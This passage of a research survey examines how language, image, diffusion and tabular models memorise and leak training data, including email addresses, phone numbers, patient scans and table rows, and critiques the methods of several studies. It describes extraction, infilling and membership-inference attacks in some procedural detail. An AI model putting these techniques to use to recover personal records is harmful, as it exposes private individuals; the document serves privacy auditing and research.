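Email addresses and telephone numbers are much shorter than 50 tokens, which makes it harder to prove that a model memorised them. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) collected 300 documents containing a real email address and 200 containing a real telephone number from the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models. Maricato gave Pythia-6.9B the text immediately before each identifier and sampled 32 continuations.

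As a control, Maricato repeated each query with a prefix from an unrelated context. An identifier counted as leaked only if the model produced it after its own prefix and not after the unrelated one. This excludes addresses so common that the model produces them after any prefix. By this standard, the model leaked 16.6% of the identifiers.

| Documents | Number | Identifiers leaked |
|---|---|---|
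| With an email address | 300 | 64 (21.3%) |
| With a telephone number | 200 | 19 (9.5%) |
| Code, markup and configuration files | 95 | 34 (35.8%) |
| Prose | 405 | 49 (12.1%) |
| All | 500 | 83 (16.6%) |

Code accounts for under a fifth of the documents but about two fifths of the leaks, so the overall figure depends heavily on how much code is in the sample. Pythia is also older and smaller than current models. Larger Pythia models leaked more than smaller ones, but a current chatbot has different training data and further training on how to respond, so its leak rate could be higher or lower than 16.6%.

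Testing with a mismatched prefix does not rule out that the model inferred the identifier from the original prefix. Suppose the text before Brandt's email address gives her full name and her employer's website. A model could work out the address from those two clues without having trained on it, and it would not do so after an unrelated prefix. Maricato's argument that a model cannot reproduce an unseen identifier by chance therefore holds only when the model has no such clues.

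Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, show how much clues in the prompt can matter. They tested multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages and measured how much of each identifier already appeared in the prompt. For the largest model, the average overlap was 90% for email addresses it reproduced and 50% for those it did not. For telephone numbers, the figures were 85% and 18%. Often the prompt contained a fax number that differed from the telephone number by only a digit or two. When they kept only prompts with an overlap below 50%, the models reproduced almost no identifiers. Given strong clues, the models could also complete identifiers from texts outside the training data.

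Luo and colleagues conclude that clues explain earlier reports of leaked personal data better than memorisation does. Their result for unseen identifiers supports this conclusion, but their filter is too strict to settle the question. It removes addresses that closely resemble their owners' names in the prompt, including any that the model has memorised. With a single greedy attempt at each address, their largest model reproduced only 1.08% of email addresses before filtering, so its behaviour may be weak evidence about Pythia's.

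Maricato could make a fairer, matched comparison by running the identifier test on documents from the Pile's held-out portion and subtracting the result. Without that, nobody knows how much of the 16.6% is memorisation. The telephone numbers are stronger evidence of memorisation than the email addresses, because a person's number can't be inferred from their name.

Maricato did compare how well Pythia-2.8B recovers ordinary continuations of training and held-out documents. For 18% of training documents, at least one sample recovered half or more of the true continuation, compared with 4% of held-out documents. Almost all of the difference came from code, where the shares were 67% and 11%. On Wikipedia articles, web pages and research papers, the model recovered hardly any more of the training documents than of the held-out ones. A telephone number is a different target from an arbitrary stretch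 of text, so these results do not refute the 12.1% for prose, but they make the missing comparison with held-out text more important.

### Completing a table row and completing a letter

Maricato's attacker and an attacker of a synthetic table both complete a partial record, but they start with different knowledge. The table attacker can get quasi-identifiers from a voter list. Maricato's attacker starts with the exact words before a telephone number, which come from the document itself, so anyone who has them will usually have the number as well. Maricato's attack is therefore most useful to someone who has only a fragment or a redacted copy of the document.

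It could also work on documents that follow a template, as many hospital letters do. An attacker who knows Brandt's quasi-identifiers could write the standard opening of such a letter, fill in her details and let the model continue. Luo and colleagues tried something similar with prompts that gave a person's name, sometimes with another contact detail, and asked for an email address or telephone number. The 13-billion-parameter model produced the right email address in about 0.06% of attempts and the right telephone number in fewer than 0.01%. Most of the correct email addresses were Gmail addresses that closely resembled the person's name. On this evidence, the table attacker's knowledge helps little against a general language model. The result may not hold for a model that a hospital has fine-tuned on thousands of letters in one format.

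The two attacks also differ in how easily the attacker can check the result. A classifier trained on a synthetic table always returns some diagnosis for Brandt, but it is a statistical guess based largely on other patients, and the attacker has no easy way to tell whether it is right. A language model may return the exact telephone number, which the attacker can check by dialling it. A random guess at a ten-digit number would succeed once in ten billion attempts, so if nothing in the prompt reveals the number, even one success is strong evidence that it was in the training data.

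This difference depends more on how many values the hidden part can take than on whether the data is a table or a text. "Sarcoidosis" is a single word, and a model with general medical knowledge might correctly supply it after a prefix that mentions prednisolone and swollen lymph nodes, even if the patient's letter was never in its training data. An attacker who wants Brandt's diagnosis from a language model may therefore get only a statistical guess, just as with a table.

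### Diffusion language models

The tests above were designed for models that generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides.

Diffusion language models seem to leak less than left-to-right models when the attacker supplies only a prefix. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of each kind with 1.1 billion parameters on the same data, then fine-tuned both on emails from the energy company Enron. They tested 3,000 prefixes that came before an email address and allowed 10,000 attempts at each. The left-to-right model had at least an even chance of producing the correct address for 213 of the prefixes, compared with only 16 for the diffusion model.

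The count also depends on the number of steps. With LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, it was 9 when the model filled in every masked token at once and 179 when it filled in one token at a time. A model that fills in several tokens in the same step chooses each one independently of the others, so they are less likely to form the exact address.

A prefix also leaves out half of what a diffusion model can use. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, consider an attacker who has obtained a redacted copy of the training data, perhaps from a court release, and asks the model to fill in the gaps. This attacker is in much the same position as one who knows every column of a patient's row except the diagnosis. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned several models on 10,000 Enron messages and compared how many email addresses each attack recovered:

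| Model and attack | Email addresses recovered |
|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, text before the address only | 16.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, text on both sides | 40.5% |
| LLaMA-2-7B (left to right), text before the address only | 35.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 16 samples ranked by their fit with the text on both sides | 49.9% |

The left-to-right model still leaked the most under its strongest attack, but by a much smaller margin than a prefix test alone would suggest.

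Before fine-tuning, LLaDA-8B filled in only 1.4% of the addresses correctly. Wang and Asokan take the increase to 40.5% as confirmation that the model recovered the addresses from its training text rather than guessing them. But fine-tuning on Enron messages would also have taught the model how Enron formed its addresses. A test on Enron messages left out of the fine-tuning would show how much of the increase comes from learning that pattern. The models were also trained on the text five times, at the end of their training, so the rates are weak evidence about text that a model processed once during pre-training.

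## Extracting training images from image generators

Diffusion is best known from image generators such as Stable Diffusion, though TabDDPM uses it to make table rows and LLaDA-8B uses a version of it to fill in text. If an image generator was trained on Ilse Brandt's chest X-ray, it may produce a picture that is recognisably her X-ray.

### From noise to a picture

During training, software mixes an image x with random noise and adjusts the network to predict the noise from the mixture:

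z = √a × x + √(1 − a) × noise

The value a runs from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise). To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives a caption.

Taken to its limit, this training produces copies. With training images x₁, …, xₙ, the best possible guess at the clean image behind z is a weighted average of the training images:

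guess(z) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖z − √a xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a))

A diffusion model that fit its training data perfectly would guess the clean image at each step by averaging the training images, giving more weight to those closer to the current noisy image. When the noise is heavy, many images have similar weights, so the guess is blurry. As the noise falls, the closest training image gets almost all the weight, and the process ends on that image. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) contrasts this with classifiers, which can fit their training data perfectly and still work on new data. Real diffusion models produce new images because they never reach a perfect fit.

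An image generator can nearly reproduce a few of its training images. With most captions, different random starts lead to different pictures. If many starts with the same caption lead to nearly the same picture, the model has probably memorised it.

### The attack on Stable Diffusion

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, turned this sign into an attack on Stable Diffusion, a model with 890 million parameters trained on 160 million images:

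1. They searched the training data for near-duplicates and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all.
3. They predicted that the model had memorised an image if at least ten of the 500 pictures were nearly identical. To avoid matching pictures that merely shared a grey background, they cut each one into 16 tiles and used the distance between the two tiles that differed most.
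4. They compared the flagged pictures with the training images.

Pixel distance confirmed 94 near-copies, and manual inspection brought the total to 109. (The paper says inspection added 13, which would make 107.) Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. For example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a training photograph of the woman of that name.

The team also attacked Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and tried images unlike anything else in the training data.

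| Model | Training images targeted | Extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 outliers | 0 |
| Imagen | 500 outliers | 3 |

The extraction rates for duplicated images, 0.03% and 2.3%, differ partly because the 1,000 most duplicated images are a more extreme selection than the top 350,000. The outliers are better evidence that Imagen memorised more, since each of the three extracted images occurred only once in its training data. Carlini and colleagues attribute Imagen's greater memorisation to its larger size, longer training and smaller dataset, but comparing two models cannot separate these causes.

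Much smaller models reproduced training images at a far higher rate. The team trained 16 models without captions, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny pictures. The models generated about a million images, which included near-copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection. That is one training image for every 820 images generated, compared with one for every 1.6 million from Stable Diffusion. The comparison is rough because the researchers searched the whole training set for matches, which an outsider could not do, and because about eight of the models had trained on each image.

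Another experiment on CIFAR-10 resembles reconstruction from tables. The attacker has the right half of an image, uses the model to fill in the left half 5,000 times and keeps the ten most promising results. Carlini and colleagues tested this on 100 images, using models trained with and without each one. The results were substantially closer to the original when the model had trained on it.

### What counts as a copy

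Carlini and colleagues measured the distance between two images a and b, each with d pixel values between 0 and 1, as

distance(a, b) = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

The researchers counted a generated image as a copy if its distance from the targeted image was at most 0.15. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. When they searched all of CIFAR-10 for matches, however, they found mostly plain blue skies and green landscapes, even with a limit of 0.05. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image but about as close to many others. A true copy was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost every other training image.

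Researchers therefore often use relative distances. One common rule counts a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. But if the training data contains Brandt's X-ray twice, a perfect copy is equally close to both, so the rule misses it. Carlini and colleagues compared the nearest distance with the average distance to 50 neighbours, which one duplicate distorts less.

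Pixel distances also fail when a picture is cropped or shifted. Researchers can instead use a neural network trained for copy detection, such as SSCD, to turn each image into a list of numbers, and then compare the lists. The result then depends on the network and the threshold. Marion and Wu count a similarity above 0.6 as a copy, while Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, require at least 0.75, so their counts are not comparable.

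A model can also copy only part of an image. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, describes "template verbatims", training images that a model reproduces largely intact. To recognise one, the tester must find the original and mask out the parts that differ. Webster found them even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. In *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI*, the synthetic tumours were closer to training examples than the healthy anatomy was. A copied tumour might identify a patient even if the rest of the scan is new. The MRI paper also acknowledges that criteria for memorisation are subjective and not standardised.

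Resemblance in style or subject is even weaker evidence. Stable Diffusion can generate a recognisable image of Barack Obama that isn't close to any one training photograph. Carlini and colleagues do not count this as memorisation, though they accept that it could harm someone's privacy. Deciding what counts as a match is also a problem for tables, but a milder one. A tester can check objectively whether two rows agree on diagnosis and postcode, but still has to decide how many columns must agree.

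### When copying starts

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces and checked for copies throughout training, using the one-third rule. Their main model produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs it had. Copies appeared later, after a number of steps proportional to the size n of the training set:

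start of copying ≈ 300 × n steps

With 1,000 photographs, copying would start at about 300,000 steps, so a developer could stop training at 200,000 and get a model that generates good faces without copying the photographs. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would start before the faces were good. For the 160 million images used in Stable Diffusion, the formula gives 48 billion steps. The constant in the formula depends on the network, the images and the training method, so this figure is not a forecast, but it shows why large models seldom copy.

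The number of times a model has seen an image does not by itself determine when it starts copying it. When Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the whole set at every step, each step showed the model every photograph once, and copying still started later for larger sets. A model with more photographs therefore needed to see each one more often before it began copying. Repetition alone could have explained the runs with batches of 512, where 300 × n steps show each photograph to the model about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the set.

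Marion and Wu confirmed the proportional rule on CIFAR-10 with up to 16,384 images and found that larger models memorised sooner. They consider it largely settled that large diffusion models do not memorise because developers stop training long before copying would begin. That explains why the typical image is not memorised, but not why Carlini and colleagues could extract 109 images. Most of those images had at least 100 near-duplicates, and an image that occurs 100 times has 100 times the weight in the weighted average above.

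*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces. The models generated similar images until memorisation began, after which each model's images increasingly resembled its own training set.

Stopping training early prevents a model from copying its training images, but the model can still leak information about them. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the loss on training images fell below the loss on new ones before copies appeared, and membership inference can exploit that difference. Carlini and colleagues chose when to stop training their CIFAR-10 models based on image quality, and a likelihood-ratio attack with reference models still identified 71% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1%. Models may also leak fragments of training examples before they reproduce any complete one, as they did in *Diffusion Models Preferentially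 Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026).

The usual quality scores do not detect when a model starts copying its training images. They measure how closely the generated images as a group resemble a set of real ones. Marion and Wu found that the scores were almost the same whether the generated images were compared with training images or unseen ones, even as the model went from producing new pictures to copying.

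### Generators trained on patients

Medical image generators are often trained on few patients, so they should start copying training images early. *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues, 2023) tested models trained on heart CT and knee MRI scans. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) reports that 59% of the training data leaked for the small heart dataset and 33% for the larger knee dataset.

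The same group's larger study, *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), detected memorisation of 37.2% of the patient data and classed 68.7% of the synthetic images as copies of real patients' scans. More training data, smaller networks and varying the images during training reduced memorisation, while training for too long increased it. The models did not use captions, so an attacker would only need to collect their output.

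These rates are thousands of times higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the tests differ. Dar and colleagues used a learned similarity measure, and two people's knee scans look more alike than two random web pictures, so the threshold has to separate copies from scans of different patients with similar anatomy. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) reports that radiologists' assessments supported the automatic measures. It also reports that other kinds of generator copied patients, but their poorer image quality made the copies harder to recognise. Some of the apparent privacy advantage of older generators may therefore come from their blurrier images.

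Using a smaller network also has drawbacks. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) found that a smaller network copied less but produced worse images and lost rare features. Those features may be the reason a hospital wants synthetic scans of an uncommon disease such as Brandt's.

### Image generators that predict tokens

Some newer generators, called image autoregressive models, work more like language models. They turn a picture into tokens and predict them in sequence, some one token at a time and others a whole layer of detail at once. Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked several of these models, all trained on ImageNet. For each model, they picked the 5,000 training images whose tokens it predicted best. As in the prefix test for text, they then gave the model the first part of each image and let it complete the rest.

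| Model | Members caught at 1% false positives | Training images extracted |
|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | 94.57% | 698 |
| RAR-XXL | 49.80% | 36 |
| MAR-H | 3.40% | 5 |

The attack did not reproduce any images from the held-out validation set, which is good evidence that the 698 extracted images are memorised. These images were nearly identical to the originals, but none matched token for token, so the exact-match test used for text would have missed them all.

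Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that autoregressive image models leak far more about their training data than diffusion models, for which the best membership attack identified only 6.38% of training images. Their comparison of 698 images extracted from autoregressive models with about 50 from Stable Diffusion is unfair, because their attacker already had the training images and supplied part of each one, while Carlini and colleagues prompted with captions alone. The membership results are more convincing because the same simple attack, run on both kinds of model, beat guessing only on the autoregressive ones. MAR-H, the autoregressive model that leaked least, uses a small diffusion model to produce its tokens.

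Model size also matters, since the same attack identified only 3.05% of members on the smallest VAR model. *ICAS* (2025) likewise found VAR-type models notably vulnerable to membership inference.

### Diffusion on tables and on images

Diffusion models allow the closest comparison between tables and large generative models, because both are trained with the same objective, and the perfect solution to that objective copies the training data. Copying should therefore increase with longer training and smaller datasets. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data*, tested this on four tables with the one-third rule. Copying rose during training and then levelled off, and it was highest when they kept only 0.1% of the rows. The effect of dataset size was less regular than for faces, and on one table, Magic, it became prominent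 only at 0.1%.

The levels were high. TabDDPM copied in 19.33% of its rows on a table called Default, and another diffusion generator, TabSyn, reached up to 80% on Magic. But the one-third rule is less reliable for tables than for images. Suppose the real records are spread evenly and vary in m independent ways. The chance that a completely new record passes as a copy is then

(1/3)ᵐ

That is 11% for m = 2 but less than 0.002% for m = 10. False alarms of this kind should be rare for images, which vary in many ways, but more common for the many tables that vary in only a few.

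The distance that Fang and colleagues use adds to the problem, because one differing category counts for at least as much as all the numerical columns together. A new row that shares its categories with only one real row can be counted as a copy even if its numbers differ. Running the rule on held-out real rows would show how many of the 19.33% are false alarms. The memorisation gap measured for TabDDPM does not depend on this rule, so false alarms would not cast doubt on the leak itself.

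Results from tables apply best to image generators trained on similarly small datasets. A hospital that trains an image generator on a few hundred patients faces much the same risk as one that fits TabDDPM to 1,000 rows, and should expect copies of its training data unless it stops training early. Stable Diffusion's training set is so much larger that a copying rate measured on a table is almost useless for predicting how often it copies, except perhaps for heavily duplicated images.

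Captions are another difference between synthetic tables and image generators. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction attacks relied on help such as captions or access to the training set. Someone who downloads a synthetic table cannot prompt it for Brandt's row, and a copy of the row would not include her name. If a caption in an image generator's training data named her, typing her name might produce her picture, and the attacker would know whose it was. Removing names from captions would prevent this, but *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) reports that the traces de-identification leaves in the prompts increase the risk of memorisation in chest X-ray generators.

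## Tabular records learned by language models and tabular foundation models

Synthetic tables and chatbots differ in both the kind of record and the kind of model involved. When a hospital feeds its patient table to a large model, only the kind of model differs from the synthetic-table case, and researchers can run both re-identification and training-data extraction attacks on the same rows.

### Writing rows as text

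To make synthetic rows with a language model, software first turns each real row into a line of text. Ilse Brandt's row might read "sex is F, postcode is 4021, diagnosis is sarcoidosis, bill is 18472.35". The hospital can fine-tune a small model on all the lines, as the generators GReaT and RealTabFormer do with GPT-2, or paste a few dozen lines into a large model's prompt and ask for more like them. Either way, the model writes new rows token by token, and software converts them back into a table.

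A generator such as CTGAN treats the bill as a quantity and produces the whole row at once. A language model writes it as a string of digits, each depending on what came before. If the model has memorised Brandt's bill, it may reproduce it with one digit wrong, giving 78472.35 instead of 18472.35. The copy differs from the original by only one character but by 60,000 in value, so an attack that compares numbers would miss the resemblance.

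Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Tables Leak*, built an attack called LevAtt on this difference. It writes the candidate record x and every synthetic row s as text and computes

score(x) = −min ℓ(x, s), over all synthetic rows s

where ℓ is the Levenshtein distance, which is edit distance counted in characters. The attacker needs only the synthetic table and, unlike in density-ratio attacks, no reference data, because a long string of digits rarely matches by chance.

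The team put 32, 64 or 128 rows from each of 35 public datasets into a model's prompt and asked for the same number of synthetic rows. They then tested whether LevAtt could distinguish the rows in the prompt from held-out rows.

| Model | Average AUC | AUC in the 20 leakiest runs | Members caught with no false positives in those 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN-v2 (built for tables) | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57% |
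| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1% |

Selecting the 20 leakiest of roughly 300 runs inflates the figures. With so few rows per run, even random scores would give the top 20 an average AUC of about 0.61, so the 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini may be due to chance. The 0.97 for the other two is far too high to be explained by chance. In one run with 128 rows of baseball data, LevAtt separated members from non-members perfectly on TabPFN-v2's output, while attacks that compare rows as numbers missed the leak.

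Ward and colleagues attribute the leak to models writing numbers as text, and LevAtt did find no leak in tables from CTGAN and TVAE, two generators that treat numbers as quantities. But their appendix shows that TabPFN-v2 also received numbers as numerical values, so writing digits as text cannot explain LevAtt's perfect score on that model. A simpler explanation for both cases is that LevAtt detects partial copies. If a model copies some of a row's values exactly and changes others, the edit distance stays small, whereas in a numerical distance one large difference can outweigh several exact matches. Writing digits one at a time is one way to produce partial copies, but probably not the only one. CTGAN and TVAE are also weak controls because they may copy less. TabDDPM, which also treats numbers as quantities but is known to memorise, would have been a better control.

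Fine-tuned generators leaked less. Among them, RealTabFormer leaked the most, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.70 across five datasets, even though its training includes a safeguard based on distance to closest record. This is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that such distances miss most leaks. Leakage also grew with the number of synthetic rows released. Releasing ten times as many rows as the training table, rather than the same number, raised the AUC by up to 20 points, much as repeated sampling helps an attacker extract text. In a simulation, rows with more digits leaked more, up to about 100 digits per row.

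### Public tables that language models know

A table saved as a CSV file is ordinary text, so a developer who collects web pages may collect tables too. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had retained of well-known datasets. In one test, the model had to continue a file from its opening rows. In another, it had to write the row that followed several consecutive rows from the middle of the file. In a third, it had to supply one highly distinctive value, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals, given all the other values in the row.

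Both models could continue all six popular datasets from their opening rows. For four of them (Titanic, Diabetes, Wine and Iris), the tests on random rows also found memorisation, and GPT-4 could generate Iris and Wine in full. For Adult and a housing dataset, the tests found evidence of memorisation only for the opening rows, which programmers often display in notebooks published online. The models reproduced no rows from five datasets that had not been freely available before 2022, though they could reproduce the column names of one, a credit dataset that requires registration. Five open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, had mostly memorised only the opening rows of the popular datasets, except for the tiny Iris dataset.

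A model that passes the test with one missing value has performed both reconstruction, as researchers define it for tables, and extraction, as they define it for text. Its success is also strong evidence of memorisation, even without a held-out comparison, because patterns in the population don't predict a measurement's last decimals. To that extent, research on tables and research on text describe the same leak. But famous datasets have many copies online, unlike a hospital's confidential table, so these results provide little evidence about a table that a model saw once.

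They do complicate experiments on public data. Ward and colleagues point out that training a language model privately on a table cannot undo the model's earlier exposure to it.

In *Tab-MIA*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on half of the tables in each of five collections, then ran simple membership attacks based on token probabilities. After three passes through the data, the attacks' AUC was close to 0.9 in most cases, similar to results for fine-tuning on ordinary text. The attacks also worked to some extent when the attacker formatted the table differently from the training data, for example as HTML instead of comma-separated values.

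The result on Adult is a better guide to the risk for private individuals than the average is. The highest AUC on Adult was 0.715, compared with 0.977 on one collection of Wikipedia tables. Even 0.715 may overstate the risk to one person, because each "record" was a block of 20 rows.

### Extracting bookings from a task bot

Some chatbots turn a conversation into a structured record. A hospital's booking bot might convert "I need a lung specialist on Friday" into

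Appointment {department = pulmonology, day = Friday}

In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,438 conversations about restaurant, train and similar bookings, then tried to extract the records without the conversations. Their attacker can query the bot and see token probabilities.

When they gave the bot only the words that introduce a record, 14% of the distinct records it generated matched the training data. To pick out the likelier matches, they ranked records by

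score = log P(rest | start) / log P(rest)

A low score means that the start of the record makes the rest much more probable than it would be otherwise. The score therefore discounts details that the model rates as likely in any record. Up to 42% of the 100 best-ranked records matched. When the attacker began with part of a real training record, the best result was above 70%. Starting with part of a record resembles an attack on a table in which the attacker knows some of the values in Brandt's row and wants the others.

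Both figures are only upper limits on what memorisation contributed. A generated record counted as a match if it was identical to a training record or part of one, so "train, Friday, two people" could match by chance. Zhang and colleagues did not subtract the match rate for conversations left out of training, as a matched comparison would require.

The attack became less precise as the attacker gave the bot more of the record, and precision began to recover only once the attacker supplied more than six details. Earlier work on ordinary text had found that longer prefixes help. The bot's training data contains the record as it stands after every turn of a conversation, so a detail from the first turn of a ten-turn conversation can appear ten times, while the complete record may appear only once. Longer records also have more plausible continuations.

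### Predicting from a table in the prompt

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, predict a row's missing value in one column. The user supplies a table in which that column is filled in, called the context, and a query row in which it is blank. The model returns a probability for each possible value without changing its weights. It can pick up the patterns in a new table because its developer trained it on many others.

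Brandt's row could be in a pretraining table, in data the hospital used for fine-tuning, or in the context. Rows used for pretraining or fine-tuning can leave traces in the weights. A row in the context is part of the input, so the risk ends when the hospital removes it.

If a hospital's diagnosis model has 1,000 patients' rows in its context and an attacker submits one patient's row as a query, the model may answer more confidently when that patient is among the 1,000. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) describes a likelihood-ratio attack of this kind on TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, to which some records in a maternal-health dataset were highly vulnerable. *TabPATE* (2026) also reports that context rows leak through membership inference.

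The attack comes from the older literature, but the route is new because the records leak from the model's context. The model has not memorised Brandt's record in its weights, and an audit of its training data would not find it. LevAtt's results for rows in a prompt are another example of this kind of leak. Both papers on context rows present differentially private methods that keep attack success close to chance. Ward and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic, at least about prediction, when they call differential privacy fundamentally incompatible with prompting because there is no training stage to protect.

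### Rows used for fine-tuning

Detecting a fine-tuning row is harder because the model bases its answers largely on the context. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, make the context uninformative. For Brandt, it might contain three copies of her row, labelled sarcoidosis, asthma and tuberculosis. The context then favours none of them, so a preference for the right answer has to come from the weights. They repeat this with 48 variations of the context and compute

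ΔS = S(fine-tuned model) − S(original model)

where S is the average loss on the correct answer and the original model serves as the reference.

Capano and Böhler, of the software company SAP, tested its model ConTextTab on ten tables and reported memorisation on eight, with AUCs of up to 0.67. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as memorisation, which is a weak criterion because random scores would exceed it about half the time and they searched 1,128 runs. The 0.67 came from a run with 512 fine-tuning rows and is too high to be chance, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the attack identified fewer than 1% of members. In another run, on beer ratings, it identified 49% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%, but only after the researchers had scrambled the members' labels; with the true labels, the AUC was 0.497.

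Even these signals mostly disappeared under more realistic training. With 512 rows per step, the researchers found memorisation of five tables when they fine-tuned a separate model on each table and kept the same rows together throughout. They found it for only one table when they trained one model on all ten tables and drew rows at random. That signal appeared after ten passes through the data, whereas developers typically use two to five.

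The high membership scores for fine-tuned language models therefore do not carry over to this kind of model. Extraction risk carries over even less, because ConTextTab can only choose among values in the context and cannot write out a row.

### Detecting a whole pretraining table

Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, test whether a whole table was in a model's pretraining data. They query the model with many altered versions of the table, including one that copies the query rows into the context with wrong labels. A model that was not trained on the table will tend to repeat the wrong labels, but one that was may still give the right ones. Each measurement reveals little on its own, so they combine up to 678 of them in a classifier, which they train on tables already known to be in or out of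 the pretraining data.

As a blind baseline, they ran the same procedure on TabPFN-2.5, which had trained on none of the tables.

| Model | Training tables | AUC | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 2.18 million real | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| TabDPT | 123 real | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| nanoTabPFN | 690,000 synthetic | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | Synthetic, then 43 real in fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.56 |

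The AUC of 0.99 calls for some caution because all the member tables for SAP-RPT-1-OSS had more than 150 rows and all the non-members had 150 or fewer. Wahdany and colleagues excluded measurements related to size, but the baseline of 0.69 shows that other differences remained. Subtracting this baseline is valid only if those differences affect both models in the same way. Reaching 0.99 also requires an auditor who already knows many of the training tables. For an outside data owner who knows only non-members, the AUC was 0.65, against a blind baseline of 0.44.

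To find out what causes the leak, the team retrained nanoTabPFN, changing one thing at a time:

| Training tables | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 synthetic | 3.7 million | 0.50 |
| 50,000 synthetic | 115.8 million | 0.50 |
| 10,000 synthetic | 3.7 million | 0.51 |
| 100 synthetic | 3.7 million | 0.72 |
| 9,321 real | 3.7 million | 0.92 |
| 8,867 artificial copies of real tables | 3.7 million | 0.90 |

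The amount of training stayed the same, so the model saw each table about twice when there were 50,000 tables and about 1,000 times when there were 100. Repetition on that scale made synthetic tables detectable. Real tables were detectable with far less repetition, and the comparison with 10,000 synthetic tables shows that the number of real tables was not the reason.

Wahdany and colleagues also conclude that model size matters little. Their evidence for this is weak, because they enlarged the model only in the setting with 50,000 synthetic tables, where there was almost nothing to detect. Whether a larger model would retain more from real tables remains untested.

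The artificial copies preserved each column's distribution and the correlations between pairs of columns, and they were almost as detectable as the real tables. Wahdany and colleagues therefore suggest that the signal can come from a table's overall statistics as well as its individual rows. The memorisation gap for synthetic tables excludes these general patterns. So an auditor could identify a hospital's table with near certainty even if the model revealed no more about Brandt than about a similar patient outside the table.

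## Which records are exposed: rarity, repetition and model size

Golob and colleagues found that when a hospital makes a synthetic table with a diffusion model, the patients most exposed to reconstruction tend to have unusual profiles. In large models, by contrast, repeated records seem to be more exposed to extraction. Most of the pictures that researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data.

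Ordinary training can expose both rare and repeated records. A rare record may contain information found nowhere else in the data, so a model can fit it only by storing it. A repeated record changes the weights a little each time it appears in training.

### Why a model may have to memorise rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a classifier sometimes cannot reach its best accuracy without memorising individual examples. The argument runs as follows:

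1. Images and texts fall into many small groups, and rare groups together make up a large part of the data.
2. A training set of n examples therefore contains many groups with only one example each.
3. If the other examples give no clue to the label of such a one-off, the model can get it right only by memorising it.
4. Memorising pays off if the group makes up about 1/n of the population, because more cases like it will come along. It gains almost nothing if the group is far rarer.
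5. One example is not enough to tell these two situations apart, so a learner that wants the useful cases has to memorise the useless ones too.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 1,000 chest X-rays, and only Ilse Brandt's, labelled "sarcoidosis", shows a certain pattern. If one patient in 1,000 has that pattern, a model that ignores her X-ray may misdiagnose one future patient in 1,000. If one in ten million has it, ignoring her X-ray has almost no effect on the model's accuracy, but the training set looks the same in both cases.

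Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model usually gets it right after training on the example and usually gets it wrong otherwise. The cost of refusing to memorise is

extra error ≥ τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

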